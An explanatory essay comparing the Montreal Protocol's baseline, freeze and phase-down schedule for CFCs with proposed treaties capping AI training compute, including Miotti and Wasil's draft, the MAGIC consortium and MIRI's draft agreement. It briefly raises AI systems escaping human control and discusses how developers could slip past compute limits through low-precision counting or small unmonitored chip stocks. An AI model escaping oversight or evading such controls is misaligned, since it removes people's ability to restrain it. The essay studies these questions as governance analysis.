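# Montreal Protocol Freezes and Phase-Down Schedules as a Model for Limiting AI Compute

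## How the ozone treaty cuts a substance and how AI rules use compute

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty that limits how much of certain industrial chemicals each country may produce and consume. Each country takes its level in a past year as a baseline, agrees not to exceed it, and cuts below it in steps on fixed dates. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have proposed international agreements that would limit computing power, or "compute", a main input to training artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some cite the ozone treaty as a precedent. AI laws already in force use compute for a milder purpose, to identify the large models whose developers must meet reporting and testing requirements.

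The chemicals at the centre of the 1987 treaty were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams, aerosol sprays and solvents. CFCs are heavier than air, but they reach the stratosphere within about two to five years, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Brief Questions and Answers on Ozone Depletion*. There the sun's ultraviolet radiation breaks them apart and frees their chlorine, which attacks ozone, the three-atom form of oxygen (O₃) that shields the ground from much of that same radiation. The attack has two steps:

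Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can start the cycle again. One atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *What are the chlorine and bromine reactions that destroy stratospheric ozone?*; the Environmental Protection Agency puts the figure above 100,000. Small quantities therefore do a lot of damage, and one country's emissions thin the ozone layer that protects all the others.

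Governments made their first agreement on ozone depletion in Vienna in March 1985. The *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) commits the parties to "appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer, to joint research and monitoring, and to the exchange of information, but it sets no limit on any chemical. The duty to control harmful activities applies only "should it be found" that they damage the ozone layer or are likely to. Article 8 allows the parties to adopt more specific rules in protocols, provided that they receive the proposed text six months ahead. A protocol is a separate treaty with its own ratification, so a state could join the Convention and its research programme without accepting any cuts. Lawyers call this design a framework convention with protocols. States signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September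 1987, a year before the Vienna Convention entered into force.

### The 1987 control on CFCs

The Protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989. The negotiators had made that date conditional on at least eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the treaty could not start with only countries that used little of them.

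Annex A of the Montreal Protocol lists eight "controlled substances", with five CFCs in Group I and three halons, bromine compounds common in fire extinguishers, in Group II. The definition in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) covers a listed chemical whether it is pure or in a mixture, but excludes any that is already inside a manufactured product, other than a container for transport or storage. A drum of CFC-12 therefore counts as an import of a controlled substance when it crosses a border, but a refrigerator containing CFC-12 does not.

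The listed chemicals differ in how much they harm ozone, so the parties gave each one a weight, called its ozone-depleting potential. This is the harm that one tonne does to ozone relative to one tonne of CFC-11. In the UN Environment Programme's online version of *Annex A*, CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114 have a potential of 1.0, CFC-113 has 0.8 and CFC-115 has 0.6. The three halons have much higher potentials of 3.0, 6.0 and 10.0. A note under the list describes the potentials as estimates that the parties will review and revise from time to time. Such a revision corrects the estimate of a chemical's harm, which has not itself changed.

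With the weights in hand, a country can work out its "calculated level" of consumption, for which UNEP's *Article 3* has the rule. The country multiplies its tonnage of each substance by that substance's potential, adds up the results within each group, and does so separately for production, imports and exports. Then:

calculated consumption = weighted production + weighted imports − weighted exports

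Production here means the amount made minus any amount destroyed by a technology that the parties have approved. Consumption means new supply to a country, regardless of when the chemical is used, so a tonne made in 1990 and stored until 2000 counts towards 1990. Governments therefore don't have to measure leaks from millions of appliances, because they can get the figures they need from a limited number of chemical plants and from customs posts. Because one party's export is another's import, trade between parties cancels out of the total. Trade with non-parties does not cancel out, and from 1 January 1993 a country could no longer subtract exports to them when calculating its consumption.

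The weights also let each country choose which substances within a group to cut. The limit applies to each group's total, so a government may cut one CFC deeply and leave another alone. It may not offset extra CFCs by using fewer halons, because the two groups have separate totals.

The negotiators chose 1986 as the baseline. That year was over when states signed, so no country could raise its own limit by producing more during the talks. UNEP's *Article 2* has one exception, for plants that were under construction or contract before 16 September 1987 and had been provided for in national legislation before 1987. A country could add such a plant's output to its 1986 production if it finished the plant by the end of 1990 and kept its consumption at or below 0.5 kilograms per person. Each party had to report its 1986 figures within three months of joining, or its best estimates if it had no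 actual data, and new figures every year after that.

The first control was a freeze, which began for CFCs in July 1989. From then on, a country's calculated consumption in any twelve-month period could not exceed its 1986 level. The same limit applied to production, except that a producing country could exceed its 1986 level by up to 10 per cent. It could do so only to supply the basic needs of developing countries or to take over production from another party that was closing plants. Developing countries with low consumption could delay all these steps by ten years. Halons were also frozen, about three years after the treaty entered into force, but the treaty did not require cuts to them.

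The treaty then scheduled two cuts for the CFCs. Consumption in each twelve-month period could not exceed 80 per cent of the 1986 level from 1 July 1993, or 50 per cent from 1 July 1998. Production had to fall by the same proportions, but could again exceed the limits for the two permitted purposes, by 10 per cent of 1986 production at the first cut and 15 per cent at the second. The 50 per cent cut would take effect automatically unless its opponents won a vote to stop it, which required two-thirds of the parties present, representing two-thirds of the parties' consumption. At London in 1990, the parties turned the schedule into a full phase-out.

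### One country's allowance

Suppose that a country makes and trades three CFCs, with the following invented tonnages for 1986.

| Substance | Potential | Production (tonnes) | Imports (tonnes) | Exports (tonnes) | Weighted consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 1.0 | 40,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 35,000 |
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 50,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| CFC-113 | 0.8 | 12,500 | 6,250 | 0 | 15,000 |
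| Weighted total | | 100,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 90,000 |

Only the CFC-113 row needs care. The country acquires 18,750 tonnes, and multiplying by 0.8 gives 15,000 weighted tonnes. The bottom row adds up each column after weighting, and the formula gives its last figure as 100,000 + 10,000 − 20,000 = 90,000. The country has two baselines, 90,000 for consumption and 100,000 for production, and the schedule turns them into yearly limits.

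| Twelve-month periods from | Share of 1986 level | Consumption limit | Production limit | Production limit with full slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | 100% | 90,000 | 100,000 | 110,000 |
| July 1993 | 80% | 72,000 | 80,000 | 90,000 |
| July 1998 | 50% | 45,000 | 50,000 | 65,000 |

By July 1993 the country must cut its consumption by 18,000 weighted tonnes. It could give up CFC-113 altogether, which would save 15,000, and cut the other 3,000 from CFC-11 or CFC-12. It could also keep all its CFC-113 and cut 18,000 tonnes of CFC-12. The treaty lets each government choose, and the choice will depend on which users can switch to a substitute most cheaply.

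From 1993, the country can no longer subtract exports to countries outside the treaty when it calculates its consumption. If 4,000 tonnes of the CFC-11 it sells abroad went to such a country, its calculated consumption would be 94,000 rather than 90,000, against a limit of 72,000, even if its production and customers were the same as in 1986.

The calculation assumes that a substance's ozone-depleting potential stays the same over time. A tonne of CFC-12 has a potential of 1.0 in both 1986 and 1998, so when the country halves its weighted tonnage, it halves the harm that its new supply can do.

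### Training compute and effective compute

AI compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. JOLT Digest, an online publication of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, defines a FLOP as a basic calculation between two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. To train a model, a developer runs a large amount of data through it and adjusts its parameters, the numerical settings that determine its output, to reduce its errors. Training compute is the total number of FLOP this takes. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10²⁶ FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros.

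FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed. An H100, a data-centre chip from the American company NVIDIA, performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed would take about 117 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and longer in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

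A developer can estimate the total training compute before training begins. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter per token. A token is a word or a piece of a word in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

There is less agreement about what belongs in the total. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from broad data. They leave out test runs and fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts the model afterwards. The European Union's AI Act counts cumulative compute, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The difference matters because, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, many improvements made after pre-training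 raise a model's capabilities as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some are worth more than a twentyfold increase, at far lower cost. Neither count includes inference, the computing a finished model does to answer users.

Regulators are interested in compute because of scaling laws, which are mathematical relationships, found by experiment, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of the error in its predictions. Loss falls fairly smoothly as developers add compute, parameters and data. It is harder to predict what a model can do for a user. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers think that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying ability grows steadily.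 A regulator who knows only a model's training compute can make a reasonable guess at its general ability but a poor one at any particular skill.

The curve also moves. Researchers find better ways to design models, train them and choose their data, so that a given level of performance takes fewer operations than it did before. This is algorithmic progress, and one estimate quoted in the same article is that for language models it is worth a doubling of the compute budget every nine months. To compare models from different years, researchers therefore use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms:

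effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

The efficiency factor is 1 in the reference year, which can be any year. If methods later become four times as efficient, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It should perform about as well as a run four times its size would have in the reference year.

This factor resembles an ozone-depleting potential, since both turn a raw quantity into a measure of what it can do. But a chemist can measure the potential of CFC-113 once and then refine the figure. Any figure for the efficiency of AI algorithms is an estimate of how far a whole field has advanced, and it soon goes out of date.

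### Compute thresholds in current law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. If rules covered "advanced" or "dangerous" models instead, developers would have to guess whether the rules applied to them. JOLT Digest argues that tests with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty and chill innovation. A FLOP count gives a definite answer, it is available before training starts, and an outsider can verify it afterwards. A compute threshold also spares most universities and small companies, because the largest training runs cost many millions of dollars. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) adds that compute is practical to regulate because it depends on physical hardware, made by a concentrated supply chain, that governments can detect, count and withhold.

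Scholefield and colleagues call the compute threshold an initial filter, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly calls it a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. Nobody in this literature treats it as a measure of danger. Some harmful systems fall below any general threshold. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little compute by the standards of large language models, and a biology model trained for a harmful purpose with as little compute would escape notice.

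US President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first government measure with a compute threshold. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly five times the estimated training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

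The European Union's AI Act uses two compute thresholds. According to State of AI's *global ai regulation corpus may 2026* (2026), regulators presume that a model is general-purpose at 10²³ FLOP, which brings basic duties, and that it poses "systemic risk" at 10²⁵. Above the higher threshold, a provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and attack. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold, and the EU's AI Office can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities.

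California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AlgeriaTech's *Three Laws, Three Philosophies*, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing risk, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act also places obligations on model developers, who must report incidents within 72 hours, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in early 2026. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* describes a December 2025 executive order directing the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, so California's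 threshold may not be secure.

Crossing any of these thresholds is legal. A company that trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in California must meet documentation and reporting requirements, but it may train another with ten times as much compute the next year under the same rules. The thresholds also apply to each model separately, so they limit neither a country's total compute nor the number of models trained just below a threshold. Like the ozone treaty, these laws specify what they cover and a unit of measurement, but they set no baseline, freeze or cuts.

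Some treaty proposals would add the missing prohibition. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the international schemes put forward since 2023 and found initial thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, generally lower than those in legislation. A few schemes also set a compute ceiling, a further threshold above which nobody may train a model. The ozone schedule is a possible template for such a ceiling because, unlike a reporting threshold, a ceiling could start at a set level and come down on fixed dates.

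A cut in FLOP, however, differs from a cut in tonnes of CFCs because more efficient algorithms get more capability from each operation. Suppose a treaty halves the largest permitted training run over a few years, as the Montreal Protocol was to halve CFC consumption, while algorithms become four times as efficient. The largest legal run then uses half as many operations but has twice the effective compute. The parties have met every target, yet the most capable model anyone may lawfully train is more powerful than when they began. A schedule built for a substance whose harm per tonne is constant may therefore fail to limit an input whose danger per unit rises.

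## The case for a compute ceiling that is lowered over time

One remedy is to lower the ceiling as algorithms improve. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) put this idea into treaty language. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, wrote it with the policy researcher Akash Wasil.

Article II sets two thresholds, measured in training compute. Above 10²¹ FLOP, the draft's Danger Threshold, a developer must show that it follows safeguards such as information security rules, risk assessments and outside audits. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the Moratorium Threshold, states must forbid anyone, civilian or military, from developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using the system. The article also bans human-level AI and artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans in most or all domains, however much compute they use. Miotti and Wasil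 treat the two thresholds as a proxy for capability.

The draft's ceiling was strict even when it was written. GPT-4 had already taken an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, twenty times the limit, and because the ban extends to possession and use, OpenAI would have had to withdraw it. The draft therefore starts with a large cut, whereas the Montreal Protocol started with a freeze at existing levels.

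Article III adds that dangerous AI systems "will require fewer computing resources over time". It attributes this to algorithmic progress and to new prompting techniques, which can get more out of an existing model by wording requests better.

### Why the ceiling would have to fall

The argument for lowering the ceiling has four steps:

1. The danger that a model poses grows with its effective compute.
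2. Algorithms improve, so each FLOP yields more effective compute every year.
3. A constant ceiling in FLOP therefore permits a more dangerous model every year.
4. To hold the permitted danger steady, the ceiling must fall as fast as algorithms improve.

Suppose that algorithmic progress doubles the effective value of a FLOP every nine months, the estimate for language models quoted earlier. After *t* years, the ceiling that keeps effective compute at its starting level is:

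ceiling = 10²⁴ ÷ 2^(t / 0.75)

| Years after the start | Ceiling that holds effective compute at 10²⁴ | Largest legal effective compute if the ceiling stays at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10²² | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 | 9.8 × 10²¹ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

With a constant ceiling, a developer could legally train the equivalent of five GPT-4s within five years. A falling ceiling would drop below 10²¹ FLOP, the bottom of the draft's regulated band, after about seven and a half years. The 1987 ozone schedule allowed nine years between the freeze on CFCs and the 50 per cent cut, but at this rate of progress a compute ceiling would have to halve every nine months.

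The arithmetic is sound, so the argument depends on whether danger follows effective compute and whether algorithms keep improving. On the first question, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, argue that compute is a guide to capability regardless of a system's design. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) quotes a figure from the research group Epoch AI that the compute behind the top models grew about 1.5-billion-fold in fourteen years. The paper describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips and cloud services that would stop any training run above a set size.

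A regulator could instead test each model for dangerous abilities. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject this as the main trigger because testers can only look for dangers they have thought of. Hausenloy and colleagues add that some abilities are discovered only after a company releases a model to millions of users. A compute ceiling applies before the model exists, which matters to people who fear that a sufficiently capable system could escape human control.

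Few people dispute that algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect new model designs and training methods to make any fixed threshold out of date soon. Scholefield and colleagues found the same expectation across the proposals they reviewed, which therefore provide for periodic revision. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the proposals come from a small group of people. Miotti co-wrote both the draft treaty and the MAGIC paper, and Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI, a campaign group with its own treaty proposal, co-wrote the Pause Button paper.

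Hausenloy and colleagues also raise the harder problem that compute may become a poor guide to how advanced a model is. They again propose lowering the threshold over time. That works if every developer can reach the same capability with half the compute, because halving the ceiling restores the old limit on capability. It works less well if two training runs of the same size start to produce very different models. A ceiling low enough to stop the dangerous run would then ban many harmless ones too.

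To decide how far to lower the ceiling, Al Ramiah and colleagues would bring back capability tests and have an expert panel revise the limit. When a new model matches an earlier model's test results with less compute, the panel would have grounds to lower the ceiling. For example, if a score that once took 10²⁵ FLOP now took 5 × 10²⁴, the panel could halve the ceiling. Because such tests are imprecise, the researchers also want a substantial safety margin. The size of each cut would depend on measured progress, so nobody could write the cuts into a treaty in advance.

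### The draft treaty beside the Montreal Protocol

Miotti and Wasil name three sources for their text: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and a 2023 proposal called the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. The Montreal Protocol is not among them, and their text differs from it in nearly every clause.

| Clause | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Miotti and Wasil (2023) |
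|---|---|---|
| What the limit applies to | Each country's yearly production and consumption | Each AI system |
| Unit | Tonnes, weighted by ozone-depleting potential | FLOP, with no weight for better algorithms |
| Baseline | Each country's 1986 level | None; one figure for every country |
| First step for the main substance or system | Freeze on CFCs from July 1989 | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Later steps | CFCs at 80% of baseline from 1993 and 50% from 1998 | Review at least once a year, with no amounts or dates |
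| Existing stock | Chemicals already inside products do not count | Ban on possession and use includes existing models |
| Exceptions | Limited extra production; ten-year delay for developing countries with low consumption | None |
| Entry into force | Eleven ratifications, covering two-thirds of estimated consumption | Two ratifications |

The proposed treaty has no baseline because it is meant to prevent a different kind of harm from the Montreal Protocol. Every tonne of CFCs does some damage, so the Montreal Protocol limits each country's total. Miotti and Wasil fear a single system that is too powerful, so ten thousand small models would not worry them in the same way, and a country that had trained many large models in the past would have no claim to a higher limit. A uniform ban addresses that danger better than national allowances, which helps explain why they turned to weapons treaties.

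The lack of dated cuts is harder to explain, because the ceiling has to fall if the argument is right. The summary at the front of the draft says that both thresholds "will need to be lowered over time", but no article obliges the parties to lower them. Article III requires a yearly meeting in Geneva to review the ceiling and says that the thresholds "will be updated". Article VI would give the power to adjust them to an international agency that the parties have yet to negotiate. If the parties cannot agree, the ceiling stays at 10²⁴ FLOP while algorithms improve.

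Under the Montreal Protocol, the 50 per cent cut would take effect unless a large majority voted to stop it, so a deadlock would have protected the ozone layer. Miotti and Wasil's draft has the opposite default, which means a deadlock would benefit anyone who wants to train a more dangerous model.

Lowering the ceiling would also outlaw models that developers had trained legally. If a laboratory trained a model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP and the parties then halved the ceiling to 5 × 10²³, the laboratory could no longer use the model or even keep a copy, because the draft makes no exception for older systems. This strictness fits the worry that prompting techniques can make an old model more dangerous without further training, but it also gives every owner of such a model a reason to oppose the next cut. Refrigerator owners had no such reason to oppose cuts in CFCs, because the ozone treaty let them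 keep the CFCs already in their refrigerators.

Two clauses in the draft would need repair. It defines a FLOP as an operation at 32-bit precision, but developers commonly train large models at 16-bit precision or lower, so a company could argue that most of its operations do not count. The draft would also take effect sixty days after the second ratification, so any two states could bring it into force, even if neither had ever trained a large model.

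A search found no draft treaty that sets a baseline year for compute and then cuts compute on fixed dates, although one may exist. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and let the treaty's own institutions make later changes.

In the Pause Button paper, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose the closest equivalent to an ozone-style production limit. Countries would agree on how many high-performance AI chips the world may make and divide the total into quotas for their manufacturers. The paper's models include the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs based on expected legitimate need, and OPEC, the oil producers' group. Governments would adjust the chip quotas in response to risk, demand and stockpiles, so this scheme has no baseline year or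 timetable either. It would also act slowly, because chips last for years and each year's permitted output would add to those already running.

### How AI proposals have used the ozone treaty

The MAGIC paper cites the Montreal Protocol in its conclusion. Hausenloy and colleagues recall that countries agreed to phase out CFCs after scientists linked them to the hole in the ozone layer, and that industry moved to safer chemicals called HFCs. They also cite the secrecy of the Manhattan Project (the American effort to build the atomic bomb) and a trade agreement that they credit with widening access to medicines. They use these examples to argue that countries can restrict a dangerous technology and share the benefits of a safe one.

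The paper draws on the ozone story mainly as an example of substitution. It expresses hope that safer AI designs will replace today's opaque models as HFCs replaced CFCs, and a footnote gives unleaded petrol as another example. But it acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence so far for the safer designs. The paper calls for a threshold that falls over time but does not discuss how the ozone treaty set its baseline or timed its cuts.

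Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the precedent more cautiously in an August 2025 seminar, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025). He said the Montreal Protocol was one of several agreements that make a treaty on AI less outlandish than it sounds, but gave the size of the AI industry as a reason for doubt. The market for CFCs was worth around $10 billion at the time of the Protocol, while NVIDIA's shares alone were worth $4 trillion. That ratio of 400 to one compares the size of a market with the value of a company. Scher's own rough estimate was that the AI industry is one and a half orders of magnitude larger than the CFC industry, or about thirty times its size.

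The Pause Button paper draws lessons from four other cases. Al Ramiah and colleagues take from the nuclear treaty the bargain in which states give up a dangerous capability in return for access to peaceful uses. They use the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model for controlling ingredients, which in AI means chips. They cite Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, as an example of a government acting fast. Their closest parallel to a falling ceiling is the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology. Its members regularly update a shared list of controlled goods, and the authors see this as a blueprint for updating compute thresholds. However, the arrangement is voluntary, and China is not a member.

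### Whether one laboratory should be exempt

Hausenloy and colleagues would let only one institution, an international laboratory called MAGIC, train above a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments would require cloud-computing companies to refuse larger runs from any other developer. MAGIC would have a monopoly on advanced AI and some of the tightest security in the world, and member states would share in whatever it achieved.

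Exempting an international laboratory from the ceiling is hard to reconcile with the reason for having one. If nobody knows how to build a very powerful system safely, the laboratory does not know either, and a system that escapes its control is just as dangerous as one that escapes anyone else's. Moving the ceiling does not solve the problem. If training runs just above it would be safe, states will want to do them for their own medical research or defence, and if they would be dangerous, the laboratory should not do them either. A rule with no exceptions is also easier to defend to governments that suspect others of seeking an advantage.

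Proposals differ on whether to exempt an international research institute from the ceiling. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty with no such exemption. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, one of Miotti and Wasil's sources, has a joint laboratory for models above 10²³ FLOP but forbids everyone, including the laboratory, to go above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil's own draft makes no exception to its ban. It gives a future agency the job of researching highly powerful AI but does not specify whether that research could exceed the ceiling. The agency could also lift the ceiling on "compelling evidence" that it can build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

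Supporters of the consortium reply that it would work differently from a company. Hausenloy and colleagues want it to start with models about as capable as existing ones, make them provably safe, and only then build slightly more capable ones. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Companies cannot easily do this because safer designs tend to cost more or perform worse, so a cautious company falls behind a reckless one. A laboratory with no competitors could wait without that risk.

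This reply meets the objection only if someone can define and carry out a proof of safety. Without one, a laboratory that kept its promise would never get beyond existing capabilities, so the exemption would do little harm but also achieve little. A laboratory that relaxed its standard would run the risk that the ceiling is meant to prevent, and member states waiting for their share of the benefits would press it to relax that standard.

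The consortium's research could also undermine the ceiling. One way to make AI systems safer is to get the same capability from smaller opaque models, which are easier to contain. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if such methods became public, developers could use them to make the largest models much more capable. The consortium's own algorithmic progress would then have made the ceiling too high. To prevent this, Hausenloy and colleagues propose vetting all research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states.

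### Miotti's position in 2026

Miotti, who now leads ControlAI, a non-profit he founded, puts less emphasis on a specific compute limit than he did in 2023. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) calls for an international prohibition on developing superintelligence, as the 2023 draft did alongside its compute ceiling, but gives no FLOP figure. He argues that the US government's response to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model, testing models before release and controlling their export, falls far short of what the threat requires. Countries in the agreement would prevent superintelligence from being built on their own territory and use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone outside who tried to build it.

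He repeated the demand in September in a *Time* article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that bills seeking a ban had by then reached legislatures in the United States and the United Kingdom.

Miotti still cites algorithmic progress, but now to argue for a deadline. Governments can enforce a ban today because advanced AI needs chips that a handful of companies make and data centres that are visible to satellites. Miotti warns that as algorithms and chips improve, the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor, possibly within a few years. The same trend would limit how far governments could lower a ceiling, since each cut would ban smaller training runs and inspectors would have to find smaller computers.

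## The case for a fixed ceiling that is later relaxed

The alternative to lowering the ceiling is to stop algorithms from improving. If nobody finds a more efficient way to train AI, a FLOP produces the same capability every year, much as a tonne of CFC-12 does the same damage every year. A fixed ceiling then stays equally strict, and the remaining question is when to raise it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worked this idea out as a full treaty text. The four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. They published the draft in November 2025 and have revised it since. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body answerable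 to both would run the system. The draft has three thresholds:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval in advance, monitoring, and permitted techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a finished model | Banned |

A developer who wants to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must first hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then be physically present and approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods on the technical body's list. The body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if it finds worrying abilities. It can also grant exceptions, even above the ceiling, for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles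 and safety tests.

The draft avoids two weaknesses in Miotti and Wasil's text. It counts operations either in 16-bit equivalents or at their actual number, whichever is higher, so a company gains nothing by training at low precision. It also lets people keep using existing models, just as the ozone treaty let people keep their refrigerators, and limits only how much further training those models can receive. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can download the parameters of many of these, so no government could recall them. Companies with large pre-treaty models would also own something that no competitor could legally build.

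### Why the ceiling is below existing models

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the proposed ceiling. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. A run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars, a small sum for a leading laboratory. Scher's group does not think the models of 2025 were dangerous in the sense that concerns it, so it needs a reason to set the ceiling below the compute used to train them.

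The main reason for a fixed ceiling is that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Scaling laws do not help much, because nobody knows which loss corresponds to a dangerous ability, and the laws hold only while algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when it is sensible to brake.

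The second reason is delay, since MIRI imagines that an agreement would take effect one to two years after it wrote the draft. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then perform like a 2025 run of 3 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That range covers both of the models above. The ceiling would therefore permit new models about as capable as the near-frontier ones of 2025, despite its lower FLOP figure.

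MIRI also suspects that the best models are close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to report that they could not rule out substantial help to novices making biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, it is too late to rely on a limit on training, and governments would have to control inference as well, which Scher and colleagues expect to require far more intrusive monitoring.

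Ignorance justifies caution but gives little reason to choose one threshold over another. The same reasoning would support 10²³ or 10²⁵ FLOP, and MIRI acknowledges this, calling its thresholds a best guess and a gamble. It is betting that nobody can build a superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP and the methods that exist when the treaty starts, or with less than 10²² FLOP and methods developed in secret. The second bet is more worrying because inspectors would not see those runs. MIRI also wanted the lower threshold to be high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

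Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. In their commentary, they use the Montreal Protocol more narrowly, as a case in which the US Congress changed domestic law to make private companies comply with a treaty.

### Why a ceiling needs limits on research

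Without limits on research, the ceiling would weaken quickly. The draft allows anyone to keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that these chips would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which makes an illegal run impractical. The next table applies threefold yearly progress to that calculation.

| Years after the start | FLOP needed to match a 10²⁴ run at the start | Time on 16 H100s |
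|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 731 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 244 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

A few months later the figure drops below 10²² FLOP, the threshold under which developers need no permission. By then, the largest legal run is equivalent to one using 81 times as much compute at the start. The technical body could lower every threshold to compensate, but inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is feasible and think it would be wrong to try.

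Steady progress at least gives warning, but a single discovery may not. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress in one step. They also worry about approaches other than deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, because a successful one might need far fewer chips.

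The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train a model on scattered chips outside monitored facilities
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips
- better ways to manufacture such chips

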